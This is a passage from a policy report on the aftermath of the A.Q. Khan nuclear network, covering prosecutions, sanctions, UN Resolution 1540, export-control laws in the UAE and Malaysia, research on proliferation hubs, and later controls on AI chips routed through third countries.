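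Some of this material, including detailed warhead designs, was dangerous to keep. But the order also removed the records of the family's dealings with the CIA and, according to Marco Tinner, the accounts that showed where the network's money had gone. A parliamentary oversight committee judged the order disproportionate, and the court found it hard to understand.

The case survived because a prosecutor found a copy of the federal police report, with 39 binders of supporting documents, in an archive in December 2008. Even so, the prosecution told the court it would struggle to prove its charges in a full trial. The judges thought the crimes deserved about five years in prison, and considerably more for Friedrich. They accepted the lower sentences because otherwise the defendants might have been acquitted or the time limit for prosecution might have expired. They gave no reduction for the work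 with the CIA, partly because they could not tell how much it had achieved without the missing files.

The same intelligence work later helped a fourth defendant, an engineer who had designed a control system for 64 centrifuges on Marco's orders. Prosecutors accused him only of work done between 19 June and 11 September 2003. The judge acquitted him in the Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 12. November 2014* (2014) because the Tinners had stopped committing their offence on 18 June, when they began cooperating with the Americans, so there was no crime for him to assist after that date.

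### Khan's pardon

Pakistan had export rules when Khan was selling centrifuges to Libya. Lin, in *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*, describes regulations from 1998 to 2000 that required a certificate for exports of nuclear equipment. The rules exempted defence agencies, but Lin doubts that Khan needed the exemption, because hardly anyone supervised him. An aide to President Musharraf said Khan had "a complete blank check".

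Pakistan's parliament passed a stronger law in September 2004, with prison terms of up to 14 years. The foreign minister said it would not apply to past conduct, so it could not affect Khan, whom Musharraf had already pardoned. Khan was a national hero for helping to build the bomb, and Time judges that this made serious punishment politically impossible. Pakistan lifted the restrictions on his movements within the country in 2009. It also refused to let the IAEA or Western intelligence agencies question him, which deprived investigators elsewhere of the best-informed witness.

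The reason for Turkey's inaction is less clear. Albright and Rietz wrote in 2012 that a criminal case there was still open but that few expected a prosecution. As a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Turkey had at least promised to control the goods.

### The American sanctions of 2009

The United States could impose sanctions without a foreign court's help, and on 12 January 2009 it announced them against 13 people and three companies. The State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) said the sanctions followed a multi-year review. The people sanctioned included Khan, Tahir, Lerch, Wisser, Geiges, Griffin and his son Paul, and Alguadis. Two of the companies were Turkish, and the third was Tradefin.

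The measures varied from person to person. According to the State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), they included a two-year ban on US government contracts and on imports from those named, and a freeze on the American assets of ten of the men. These penalties could hurt a trading company that needed American customers or banks, but they meant much less to a retired engineer. They also came five years after the network was exposed.

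The list also reflected American interests. It included Lerch, whose German prosecutors had complained of poor cooperation from Washington less than three months earlier. The Tinners, whom the CIA had paid, were not on it, and neither was any company in Dubai. The United States ended its sanctions on Tahir at his request in December 2019, according to the State Department's *Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu (BSA) Tahir's Request to Terminate Sanctions* (2019).

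## The duty placed on every state and the new laws in the hubs, 2004 to 2025

On 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It required every country to control the movement of goods for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including cargo only passing through its territory. The United Arab Emirates passed its first law on strategic goods in 2007, and Malaysia followed in 2010. Foreign pressure seems to have contributed more to both laws than the resolution did.

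### What the resolution requires

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) was adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace and allows the Council to bind all members. Its central provision, paragraph 3(d), requires all states to maintain "appropriate effective national export and trans-shipment controls" over the weapons themselves, their means of delivery and "related materials". These controls must include laws on export, transit, transshipment and re-export, checks on end users, and penalties. States must also control any financing or transport of such trade that would contribute to proliferation.

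A government could therefore no longer excuse itself by saying that its country made no centrifuges. When a flow-forming machine is shipped from a factory in one country to a secret workshop in another, paragraph 3(d) covers each port and trading company on the way. The *1540 Compass* (2024), a journal from UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute, stresses that the duty applies whether or not a state belongs to an export control group.

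Paragraph 3(c) covers brokering in weaker terms. States must have border controls and law enforcement to combat "illicit trafficking and brokering", in accordance with their own legislation. A government whose law does not mention brokering could argue that it has no illicit brokering to combat. Border controls are also poorly suited to stopping a dealer who arranges a sale by telephone between two other countries.

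The resolution has no list of goods. A footnote defines related materials as items "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", or on national control lists, that could be used for the weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is evidently such an arrangement, so the casings made at Shah Alam would count as related materials, although Malaysia never joined the group. Ordinary aluminium bars would not, unless Malaysia had put them on its own list. The text has no catch-all control, and it only "calls upon" states to draw up national lists "when necessary".

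The resolution also leaves unclear whose purchases the controls must stop. Much of it concerns non-State actors, meaning people or bodies that do not act under a state's lawful authority. Libya's government was not one, and nobody has settled whether Khan was. UNICRI reads all of paragraph 3 as a way to keep goods from non-State actors. But Brewer (2024), a former coordinator of the UN's experts on the resolution, points out in *Resolution 1540 (2004) and Proliferation Finance* that the financing part of paragraph 3(d) leaves open who the proliferator is. Brewer's reading is closer to the wording, since paragraph 3 refers to preventing proliferation in general.

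### "Appropriate"

Paragraph 3(d) uses the word "appropriate" three times, and the resolution does not define it. A poor country with no nuclear industry could argue that a short law and a few customs officers are appropriate for its needs. This argument could revive the idea of exempting states without the industry, even though the resolution binds every state.

The reply is that controls must also be "effective", and that which controls are appropriate depends on what a country does. A country that mainly runs a container port has little use for an office that licenses reactor parts, but it needs the power to stop and open cargo. This second reading fits the text better, because paragraph 3(d) names transit and transshipment separately from export, and countries without relevant industry handle both kinds of traffic.

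The resolution gives nobody the authority to choose between the two readings. It set up a committee of Council members, now called the 1540 Committee, and asked every state to send it a first report within six months. The committee reports to the Council on implementation but has no power under the resolution to declare a law inadequate or to punish a state for having none.

The vague standard had a precedent. According to Blackford, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called in 2000 for "appropriate national rules and regulations" on nuclear and dual-use transfers. A stricter standard might have lost votes, and would have been hard to write for 191 countries whose trade differed so much. But states waited 21 years after the resolution for the committee's first technical guide on export controls, which is voluntary. In a United Nations statement of November 2025, the committee's chair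 announced that it had approved the guide two months earlier.

### Fifteen votes

All 15 Council members, including Pakistan, voted for Resolution 1540, according to the official meeting record (UN Security Council (2004)). The unanimity is a little misleading, because the text "was not easily adopted" and the Council held an open debate six days before the vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

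The main objection was that the Security Council was acting as a legislature. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, but the Council's 15 members had decided what laws all other countries had to pass. Developing countries had already complained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group wrote rules without them, even though those rules did not legally bind non-members.

Opponents had little prospect of overturning the resolution in court. A Chatham House paper concluded that states must treat any Council resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice agrees to hear a case about it. But a government that resents a duty can carry it out slowly or only on paper. The Acronym Institute found in an early review that the way the Council had negotiated the resolution left some states suspicious of how it would be enforced, even when they shared its aims. The review was still fairly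 hopeful, since states were asking for advice and some had begun to think about their export controls for the first time.

The drafters had tried to reassure doubters. Paragraph 5 leaves rights and obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty unchanged, the preamble warns against hampering peaceful cooperation, and paragraph 7 invites richer states to help those that lack laws, experience or money.

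Blackford preferred a treaty on nuclear export controls as the eventual solution, which would have met the objection about consent. In the meantime he wanted every state to adopt the Zangger Committee's trigger list, which would have supplied the list of nuclear equipment that the resolution lacks. He thought most would accept it because it rests on a treaty they had already joined. But the hubs could have stayed out of a new treaty. Malaysia had not even signed the Additional Protocol. The Council's method was better for reaching hubs, however much goodwill it lost.

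Speakers at a Security Council meeting in August 2025 still disagreed over export controls and the peaceful use of technology, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. They also called for an end to a political deadlock that was holding up the committee's work programme and the appointment of experts to vacant posts. UNODA's *1540er* (2026) reports that the United States gave the committee's annual briefing in March 2026 because the Council had not yet appointed chairs for its committees that year.

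### What the official figures count

The committee keeps a matrix for each country, a table of the measures that the resolution calls for. Its rows include border controls, brokering, export legislation, licensing, control lists and the financing of exports and transshipments. The committee added up the results in comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022 (1540 Committee, 2025). The next is due in December 2027. The 2016 review, quoted in the Stimson Center's *Integrated Implementation of Strategic Trade Control Regimes* (2022), found that "significant efforts remain to be made" by many states on matters including export controls.

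Brewer reports that in the 2022 review about 58 per cent of UN members, or roughly 112 of 193 states, had measures relevant to the financing of exports and transshipments. The share had not changed significantly since 2016. Controlling this financing is one of the duties in paragraph 3(d), so about 80 states had nothing on record for a duty that had bound them for 18 years. The figure does not measure how many states control transshipment itself, since a country may regulate the cargo but not the money, or the reverse.

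Even the 58 per cent figure is too high, because most of the laws it counts deal with terrorist financing, money laundering and financial intelligence units. Such a law might help investigators trace a payment to a trading company in a free zone, but it does not oblige a bank to ask whether the cargo needs a licence. Neither these laws nor a requirement for banks to ask about licences would have detected the two briefcases of cash that Tahir described.

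The same review gives a more favourable figure of 88 per cent, up 5 per cent from 2016, for the separate duty in paragraph 2 to prohibit the financing of non-State actors' weapons activities. This figure counts measures rather than states. If 100 countries could each take ten measures, 88 per cent might mean that every country had taken eight or nine, or that 88 countries had taken all ten and 12 had taken none. A smuggler needs only one of those 12, so an average of this kind is weak evidence about hubs.

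Brewer attributes the lack of progress on trade financing to its low priority, and regrets that the committee did not adopt the stronger language that some members proposed in 2022. He expects more from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It publishes peer reviews of each country, and governments work hard to improve their laws before they are reviewed. But when he wrote, its requirements on weapons financing covered only UN sanctions against North Korea.

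### Laws on paper

A completed row in the matrix shows that someone judged one of a country's legal texts relevant, not that customs officers open containers or prosecutors bring cases. South Africa had adequate laws when Tradefin built its piping system for Libya. The Chaudfontaine Group describes the matrices as a useful reference for organising technical assistance and identifying the main elements of a control system, which is a more modest purpose than measuring how well the system works.

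O'Neil Hamilton, who formerly coordinated work on the resolution in the Caribbean, goes further in a letter to UNICRI's journal. He calls much of the compliance he has seen "performative", meaning firm statements of support, selective compliance and token measures. He writes that states in several regions have improved their implementation rates over the past decade without necessarily reducing the risk, and that more frequent reporting has not always led to matrices that list solid laws.

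Hamilton does not blame the officials. There are often few of them, they report under several treaties, and they change jobs so often that expertise is lost. Their governments understandably put food, health care and schools first. These are serious reasons to ask less of a poor country that handles little trade, or at least to give it more help before expecting much. They apply much less to Dubai, a rich trading city, or to Malaysia, which had enough industry to make centrifuge parts.

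### Why Malaysia waited six years

Malaysia sent its first report to the committee in 2004, the same year its police found no law against SCOPE's exports. Stephanie Lieggi, a specialist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, examined that report in a 2010 article. The report described export laws "based on economic reasons", with no comprehensive system for weapons-related goods, and gave little sign that officials understood transshipment or brokering controls. Yet the government listed no weaknesses, declared that Malaysia "does not require assistance", and offered to consider requests for help from other states.

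The government had economic reasons to wait, because it saw controls mainly as a threat to trade and development. Many Southeast Asian governments shared this view, distrusted the supplier groups and called Resolution 1540 an unfunded mandate. Lieggi also blames a shortage of funds and technical skill in the region, though Malaysia had told the committee that it needed no help.

Paul Winter, a political scientist who published an interview study of the Malaysian decision in 2023, adds that Malaysia had little security to gain from controls, since a Libyan bomb would have posed no particular danger to it. Malaysian exporters would have borne the cost of licensing, while other countries would have received most of the benefit.

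By 2008 Malaysia had more to lose by delaying new export controls. Lieggi counts at least six cases from August of that year in which the United States charged, convicted or sentenced people over military technology sent through Malaysia. In a typical case, buyers gave American firms false information about the end user, had the goods sent to Malaysia and shipped them on to Iran. In February 2009 the American ambassador, James Keith, said in a speech in Washington that Malaysia needed "the political will to give priority to this set of policies".

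Foreign governments were also helping Malaysia with the practical work of setting up export controls. An American programme helped Malaysian officials draft regulations and plan a licensing system. Japan invited them to its annual export control seminars. In 2008 a German agency working for the European Union identified Malaysia as an important partner and supported seminars on drafting the law.

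Najib Razak became prime minister in 2009. According to Lieggi, he wanted warmer relations with the United States and recognised that weak trade controls stood in the way. That November, Malaysia's ambassador to the IAEA voted against a resolution rebuking Iran, joined only by Cuba and Venezuela, and his government recalled and dismissed him. The dismissal suggests that priorities had shifted. As Pollack retells it for Arms Control Wonk, however, the ambassador had instructions to vote with the Non-Aligned Movement and had not expected its other members to split. The incident may therefore owe as much to confusion as to a change of policy, though the government was unwilling to stand by the vote.

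Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in early April 2010, days before President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit in Washington, where Najib met Obama. Pollack notes that the government denied any connection. Lieggi nevertheless lists the Act among the "house gifts" that countries brought to the summit, and American experts had helped to draft it.

### Norms, payments and a new leader

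Winter compared three explanations for the Act: Malaysia's acceptance of the international norm against spreading these weapons, side payments from outsiders (political or economic benefits in return for the law), and political leadership. He concluded that the main causes were side payments, especially from the United States, and Malaysia's change of leader.

The timing supports him. Resolution 1540 had bound Malaysia since 2004, so the duty alone cannot explain why the government acted in 2010. By then the prime minister had changed, and so had what Washington seemed ready to offer. Norms might still have had a slow effect, as officials attended seminars and other countries passed laws. But if the government had acted only because it had come to accept the norm, it would have had no special reason to finish the legislation in the week before a summit.

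This explanation is somewhat uncertain. Winter interviewed officials in 2018, eight years after the Act. They included a former head of Malaysia's strategic trade office and a trade ministry official, who would know how the system developed but not necessarily why the cabinet agreed to it. The two main causes are also hard to separate, because American goodwill was worth more to a leader who wanted a closer relationship with the United States. Najib's predecessor had not acted, although American help with export controls was already available. He may also have avoided the subject because his son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, but that is conjecture.

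Resolution 1540 helped to determine what the Act contained, although Washington and Najib probably determined when Malaysia passed it. Lieggi describes the Act as a significant step towards complying with the resolution, and it covered transshipment and brokering, which Malaysia had shown little understanding of in its 2004 report.

### The Strategic Trade Act

The Act outlaws shipping materials for weapons of mass destruction through Malaysia. It defines such weapons as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the systems designed to deliver them. It provides for a Strategic Trade Controller to run a more unified licensing system. It also extends controls to strategic goods that only change ships in Malaysian ports, and gives the government a basis for regulating brokers. According to Lieggi, offenders face at least five years in prison and large fines.

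Malaysia could have charged Tahir under such a law, but officials would still have had to recognise SCOPE's parts as controlled goods. Diplomats in Malaysia told Lieggi that officials would be reluctant to block high-technology exports without clear proof of a weapons purpose. A customs officer was unlikely to have such proof, since even Malaysia's nuclear specialists had struggled to identify the parts in 2004. Najib promised at the summit that the enforcement agencies would get the resources they needed, but money alone would not give them staff who knew centrifuge designs.

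Malaysia was still extending its controls 15 years after its Act of 2010. The *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 12 August 2025 the trade ministry introduced export, transit and transshipment controls on items usable for nuclear weapons or missiles. The ministry had issued a similar directive on advanced AI chips a month earlier. The August directive may have covered goods that fell below the thresholds on existing lists, or it may have filled a gap in the controls. Either way, anyone who assumed the 2010 Act was complete would have overestimated what Malaysia controlled.

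### What moved the UAE

The UAE passed its law in 2007, three years before Malaysia and only three years after the network's exposure. The evidence about its motives is much weaker than the evidence about Malaysia's. Lieggi writes that Dubai tightened its transshipment controls "under pressure from the United States and other international partners", but she mentions this in passing, to explain why traffickers then turned to Malaysian ports. Her remark does not show how the pressure worked or how much it contributed to the law.

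Lieggi's account is at least consistent with Winter's. She writes of pressure on Dubai and Winter of payments to Malaysia, but the two terms may describe similar bargaining, since Washington can offer better relations as a reward or withhold them as a penalty. The UAE may have had more to lose, because much of Dubai's trade is reselling other countries' goods, and that trade would suffer quickly if supplier governments stopped trusting buyers there. A Malaysian manufacturer that exports its own products depends less on that trust. This could explain why the UAE moved first, though nobody has tested the idea with interviews like Winter's.

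The UAE has since publicly supported the resolution. In March 2023, its mission to the UN told the Security Council that it welcomed the ten-year renewal of the committee's mandate, and called for "strict controls, and mutual accountability". This is poor evidence that the UAE passed the law out of conviction, because such support is easy to give and came 16 years after the law.

Even if foreign pressure was the main reason for the new laws in both hubs, the universal duty made that pressure easier to apply. If the Council had bound only states with a nuclear industry, the United States would have been asking Malaysia and the UAE for a favour, and either could have replied that the rules did not concern it. After April 2004 the United States could ask them to carry out an obligation they already had.

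## Research on how hubs are chosen and whether the laws moved the trade, 2004 to 2025

The laws that the UAE passed in 2007 and Malaysia passed in 2010 would have achieved little if buyers then sent their goods through another country. Whether they would depends on why they had chosen Dubai or Malaysia. Buyers attracted by weak laws should leave when the laws are tightened, but those who came for the port, or because a friend ran a company there, might stay and take more care with the paperwork.

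### State resources, technology or friends

In 2012 the political scientist Justin Hastings published a study of the Khan network's geography, focusing on coordinators, the people who bring buyers and sellers together and move the goods between them. Coordinators with government backing can use embassies, diplomatic pouches and state transport planes, and can send goods straight from the seller's country to the buyer's. Private coordinators depend on commercial ports and airlines, and on local conditions that let them work undisturbed. Few places offer all of this, so Hastings expected private coordinators to concentrate their shipments in a handful of countries. He used Pakistan's purchases for its own programme as an example of state-backed buying and the Libyan order as an example of private coordination.

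Lieggi (2013), in *Technology, not Geography, Drives Current Nuclear Trafficking Decision Making*, replied that the model suited Khan but would not predict later cases. She argued that in more recent Iranian and North Korean cases, the technology a buyer wants has influenced the route more than state support or the coordinator's location. A diplomatic pouch, for example, is little use for a large machine. North Korea could have used state transport for its transfers to Myanmar but chose commercial shipping, and Pakistani brokers kept using Dubai after the Khan network ended. In her view, traffickers look for the most efficient supply chain, much as other trading companies do, and a big shipping centre also makes them almost anonymous.

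The Libyan order supports part of each argument. The network seems to have chosen where to buy and make things based on technology, as Lieggi would expect, and where to ship them from based on logistics, as Hastings would expect.

Hastings's division between state-backed and private coordinators fits the history less well. The Canadian inverters went through Dubai by 1980, when Khan's buyers had the full backing of the Pakistani state. Salisbury (2019) argues in *An Evolving State of Play?* that states change how they use their own resources as other governments try to stop them. Once supplier governments were watching for Pakistan's buyers, a private company in Dubai may have been more useful than an embassy.

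Hastings has since moved closer to Lieggi's position. Hastings (2019) writes in *Hybrid Networks and the Future of Proliferation* that states can no longer pursue nuclear weapons with their own resources alone and must work with private brokers, who can move goods for them but also make the network more vulnerable. The remaining disagreement is over what those brokers need from a country.

### What a third country is used for

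Hastings followed one network through several hubs, while Salisbury's article on Malaysia compared the Khan, Iranian and North Korean networks in that one country. Differences between the three are therefore less likely to come from the country's geography or economy.

Salisbury offers what he calls a loose typology of how networks use third countries. He distinguishes transshipment from re-export, and treats manufacture in the third country as a rarer use. He also distinguishes people who know the goods are for a weapons programme from those who do not. He borrows the term "footprint" from business writing to describe a network's presence in a country. The table applies these distinctions to the two hubs.

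| | Dubai | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Goods passing through | Centrifuge parts for Iran in 1994–1996, and most of Libya's order | American and European parts for Iran, especially in cases from 2008 and 2009 |
| Local company as buyer | Khalid Jassim General Trading; Gulf Technical Industries | Prisma Wibawa for Swiss-bound aluminium; later, small trading firms buying for Iran |
| Manufacture | None known | SCOPE's casings and other parts; rotors for Libya's first machines |
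| Who knew the purpose | Tahir | Urs Tinner, but apparently not SCOPE's managers |
| Footprint | Trading companies and warehouses, for over 20 years | A factory for about two years, then offices |

A law that requires licenses only for exports could cover the factory but not transshipment or brokering. A factory is also much harder to move than a trading company. SCOPE's took well over a year to set up, whereas a trading company needs little more than a registration and a bank account. A new law might therefore drive out manufacturing permanently but only inconvenience trading firms.

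Salisbury's finding that personal ties and economic development often matter as much as lax rules comes from three networks in a single country. It is good evidence that these factors can decide a network's choice of hub, but it doesn't show how often they do. He also compares such hubs with the places where merchants profit by selling to countries under economic sanctions, which have much in common with them even though the two kinds of trade differ. If he is right, a government trying to predict the next nuclear hub should look at where the embargoed country already buys its ordinary goods.

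### Rings and stars

Braun and Chyba feared that developing countries would form "proliferation rings" and trade weapons technology among themselves. Their main example was a barter between North Korea and Pakistan. North Korea reportedly began supplying plans for its Nodong missile as early as 1993. Pakistan tested its own version in April 1998, and Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending centrifuge blueprints and components to North Korea that year. If enough countries could supply one another with the technology they lacked, they would no longer need the established suppliers, whose export controls would become irrelevant.

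Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, thought the networks looked more like stars, with several customers around one central supplier. The customers lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how engineers gain by doing the work, and could not get it from one another. Montgomery pointed out that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been unable to shorten their development times much, even with outside help. Libya fits this description well. It tested one centrifuge in five years and never finished a cascade.

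Russell and Boureston (2012), in *Illicit Trafficking Challenges*, set out Montgomery's three basic shapes, the third being a clique, in which every member deals with every other. The effect of removing one member is easy to work out for a network of six:

- A star has five links. Removing the centre leaves none, but removing any other member leaves the remaining five connected.
- A ring has six links. Removing any member leaves four, and the other five can still reach one another along the chain.
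- A clique has 15 links. Removing any member leaves ten, and the other five still deal with one another directly.

Montgomery therefore recommended putting pressure on the centre, meaning a country like Pakistan that supplies the technology. He called such countries hubs, but his advice does not carry over to a transshipment port like Dubai. Pakistan was the origin of the designs and many of the parts, and Libya would have had no centrifuge design to order from without Khan's laboratory. If the network had lost Dubai, it would have needed another port and somebody reliable to run it. It had already planned to send the South African piping through Jordan, so it could evidently find other routes for some goods.

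Closing the Dubai hub would still have delayed the Libyan order, possibly for a long time. Tahir ran the order from there, and replacing him might have taken years. Russell and Boureston cite the French researcher Bruno Gruselle, who found that Khan made the first contact with a customer himself and then left the work to his main associates. The Libyan order thus had one centre for designs in Pakistan and another for logistics in Dubai.

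The danger that Braun and Chyba described had not fully arrived by 2003. Khan's network still bought from established suppliers, so those suppliers' controls could still catch purchases. But Braun and Chyba were writing about what would happen if the rings went unchecked. Closing a hub would then achieve even less, because two governments trading directly can use their own aircraft.

### Iranian buyers after Khan

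The best-documented trade through these hubs after 2004 supplied Iran, mostly with aircraft, missile and electronic parts rather than centrifuges. In 2008 American prosecutors charged a Malaysian, Brian Kaam, and two Malaysian firms over exports of controlled American goods to Iran, according to an article published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). In 2009 they brought a case against Majid Kakavand and a Malaysian company, Evertop Services.

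Much of Salisbury's evidence comes from leaked cables in which the State Department asked other governments to stop particular sales. The cables name ten Malaysian companies, but he found only seven of them in the company registry. The companies seem to have formed two clusters, and firms from both tried to buy the same drone technology from a Japanese manufacturer. Salisbury could not tell whether they were cooperating or competing.

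Companies in Malaysia looked for crystal oscillators in Switzerland, data acquisition systems in Belgium, and a German machine for shaping metal. Lieggi's argument explains why the buyers approached those countries, but the technology does not explain why such different goods all went through Malaysia. Transport may be part of the reason, since one American indictment lists an Iran Air flight number. These cases cannot settle the question because Salisbury selected them for their connection with Malaysia, and buyers may have sent other kinds of goods elsewhere.

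At least two cases did involve nuclear goods. An unnamed Malaysian firm took part in an attempt to buy Russian neutron generators, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. In 2014 Nicholas Kaiga, a Belgian, pleaded guilty in the United States over aluminium tubes bound for Iran through Malaysia that could have been used to make centrifuges.

Companies in the UAE often worked with partners elsewhere. Iran Watch's *Crackdown on Iranian Network Underscores Pattern in Illicit Procurement* describes a network that included several UAE trading companies and used a company in Hong Kong for transshipment. One of the UAE firms, Omid General Trading, supplied equipment for power plants and the oil industry, so it could plausibly order a wide range of machinery. Project Alpha's *New Alpha case study* (2015) follows Daniel Frosch, an Austrian who traded for more than a decade from Austria, the UAE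 and the Philippines. The United States accused him of supplying Iran's missile programme, and he pleaded guilty in Austria in December 2014 to breaking its trade laws. Authorities in at least five countries had tried to stop him. A trader with offices in several countries can respond to a new law in one by sending orders from another.

### The count of 122 cases

*Iran's illicit procurement* (2015), by Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London, is the most useful count of such cases. It examined where Iran had bought nuclear-related goods and which countries the goods had passed through. Salisbury gives some of its figures, and the shares in the table are calculated from those.

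| Country | Cases | Share of 122 | Enrichment industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 38 | 31.1% | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 13 | 10.7% | No |
| United States | 6 | 4.9% | Yes |
| Austria | 5 | 4.1% | No |
| Spain | 4 | 3.3% | No |
| Malaysia | 3 | 2.5% | No |
| Malaysia and Singapore together | 2 | 1.6% | No |
| All others | 51 | 41.8% | Not given |

An exemption for countries without an enrichment industry would have covered at least 27 of these cases, or 22 per cent. China and the United States, which it would not cover, account for 44 cases, or 36 per cent. Some of these countries may have been sellers rather than hubs. China's high figure could reflect goods made there as much as goods shipped through it, and the American cases may mostly concern goods made in the United States.

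The larger problem is that the count includes only cases that somebody detected and made public. Each figure is the number of shipments multiplied by the unknown chance that a shipment became public. China has nearly 13 times as many cases as Malaysia alone, so the two could have had equal traffic only if a shipment through Malaysia was about a thirteenth as likely to become public. That is possible but a lot to assume. The UAE's lead over Malaysia is much less secure. It is 13 to 5 when the two cases shared with Singapore are counted, so the two countries would have had equal traffic if a shipment through the UAE was 2.6 times as likely to become public. The order of Austria, Spain and Malaysia means almost nothing, since one or two more cases would change it.

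Detection also depends on which country is investigating. Russell and Boureston cite more than 250 cases that the US Justice Department reported in the five years to January 2012, all of them American. They expect similar numbers in other industrial countries and assume that other shipments succeeded undetected. American agencies have more reason to pursue American parts than Chinese ones, so published cases probably overstate the role of hubs that handle American goods.

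### What would show that a law moved the trade

A convincing test of whether the laws moved the trade would need the dates of the shipments, since a prosecution may follow years later. Kaiga's plea came four years after Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, but that doesn't show when the tubes were shipped. The test would also need a similar hub without a new law, to show what would have happened anyway, and a measure of how hard officials were looking in each place. The best evidence would show that the same buyers had closed one office and opened another.

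Case counts alone can be misleading. Suppose that 100 illegal shipments a year pass through a port and officials detect five of them. A new law then drives half the trade to a neighbouring port, and better-trained officers detect ten of the 50 shipments that remain. The count at the first port has doubled although its illegal trade has halved. If nobody checks cargo at the second port, the count there stays at zero. An analyst with only these figures would conclude that the law had failed and that no trade had moved.

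Reports of illicit Iranian procurement fell sharply in the year to June 2015, for reasons that were uncertain. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *U.N. Panel Reports “Drastic” Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement*, note that the UN Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions on Iran, had confirmed no new case that year. The panel (2015) thought that Iran might be buying less, or that governments might be holding back reports to protect the nuclear talks. Researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, writing about a similar slowdown, added that Iran might have become better at hiding its purchases or that newspapers might have lost interest. Of these four explanations, only the first would mean that the trade itself had shrunk.

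The best evidence that a law moved the trade is the increase in Malaysian cases in 2008, the year after the UAE's law. Lieggi made this connection in her 2010 article. But we know about most of these cases from American courts and leaked American cables, so the increase could also mean that American investigators had begun to look harder at Malaysia. There is no comparable set of documents from before 2007.

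Even this comparison is impossible for Malaysia's own law. The cables that Salisbury cites on Iranian purchases date from May 2008 to November 2009, before parliament passed the Act, and the Project Alpha figures he gives are undated totals. Company registrations might provide a better test, because a front company leaves a record even if nobody catches its shipments. If a cluster of Iranian-owned firms registered in Malaysia soon after the UAE acted, and somewhere else after 2010, that would be good evidence that the trade moved. Researchers would still have to know which firms to look for, and three of the ten in the cables were not in the registry.

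There is better evidence that neither law ended the use of these hubs. In 2017, seven years after the Malaysian Act, a UN panel described a North Korean arms business operating from Malaysia. AMLP Forum's *FinCEN identifies $9bn in Iranian shadow banking activity* summarises a US Treasury analysis of payments in 2024, which found Iranian front companies mainly in the UAE, Hong Kong and Singapore. The payments came 17 years after the UAE's law, but they included oil revenue, and the law concerned goods, not banking. US Treasury's *2026 NPFRA*, an assessment of how weapons programmes raise and move money, describes procurement networks as highly adaptive and reports that the weaknesses Treasury identified in 2024 had persisted.

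One reason may be that smugglers had little to fear. *Why do entities get involved in proliferation?* (Salisbury, 2018) draws on criminology suggesting that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. Export control offenders rarely face a high likelihood of arrest or conviction. American prosecutors indicted the Australian trader David Levick in 2011 over exports to Iran that involved Malaysia, and seven years later they still had not obtained his extradition. Malaysia's five-year minimum sentence would have deterred a trader only if he expected someone to inspect his cargo.

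The effect of a law may also depend on the customer. *Success and failure in nuclear proliferation network strategies* (Hastings, 2021) compares Iran, which relied on brokers of Iranian origin and a few transshipment countries, with North Korea, which used outside brokers in many more. Iran's network was relatively secure against informers but easier to interrupt because it had fewer alternatives. North Korea's was less secure but could move more freely. Hastings attributes North Korea's success in building a bomb, and Iran's failure, partly to this difference. Two countries are too few to establish that, and Iran's leaders also had political reasons to hold back. His account still implies that a strict law in Dubai should hinder Iran more than North Korea. *Technology, Materials, and Knowledge Transfer in Nuclear Proliferation Networks* (Hastings, Stulberg and Baxter, 2025) proposes measuring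 such differences by recording who belongs to a network, how its members are connected and what conditions they work in, though the data would still come from networks that somebody had already found.

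## AI chips diverted through third countries, 2022 to 2026

Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE all handled goods for Khan's network, and all three are also involved in the trade in advanced AI chips. The United States, where Nvidia, the main designer, is based, claims control over these chips even after they leave the country. Sending them on from Malaysia to China without an American licence therefore breaks American law, whether or not it breaks Malaysian law. But the US government also decides which countries can buy chips without a licence, and until November 2026 it let most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore do so.

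### Which destinations needed a licence

The first controls, issued in October 2022, covered advanced chips bound for China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them to many more countries, using country groups that the Commerce Department already used for other purposes. Chips needed a licence if they were going to a country in group D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) or D:5 (arms embargoes), unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. The bureau would normally refuse licences for Macau and the embargoed countries, which include China, and normally approve the rest.

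The rule also required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country, wherever the company took delivery. A Chinese firm therefore could not avoid the control by ordering through a branch in Kuala Lumpur. The table shows how the published rules applied to a buyer without such a parent.

| Rule | UAE | Malaysia and Singapore |
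|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | No licence | No licence |
| November 2023 | Licence, normally approved | No licence |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Licence above a small-order allowance, within a national cap | The same |
| July 2026 | Access for individually approved entities | No licence |

Chip exports to the UAE needed a licence from 2023 because the country was in the missile technology group. Malaysia and Singapore were in none of the three D groups that triggered the requirement. The distinction therefore came from older concerns about missiles, not from an assessment of how likely traders in each country were to resell chips. Dubai's role in the Khan network would have justified suspicion of the UAE, but Malaysia's role would have justified some too.

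In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. Under the 2023 scheme, this alone would have ended the licence requirement for chips. But the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS upgrades UAE export control status* (2026) explains that the new rule also set up a separate approval system for advanced computing goods, which limits access to individually approved entities. An unknown company in Malaysia could still order chips more easily than one in the UAE, even though the UAE now had the better general status.

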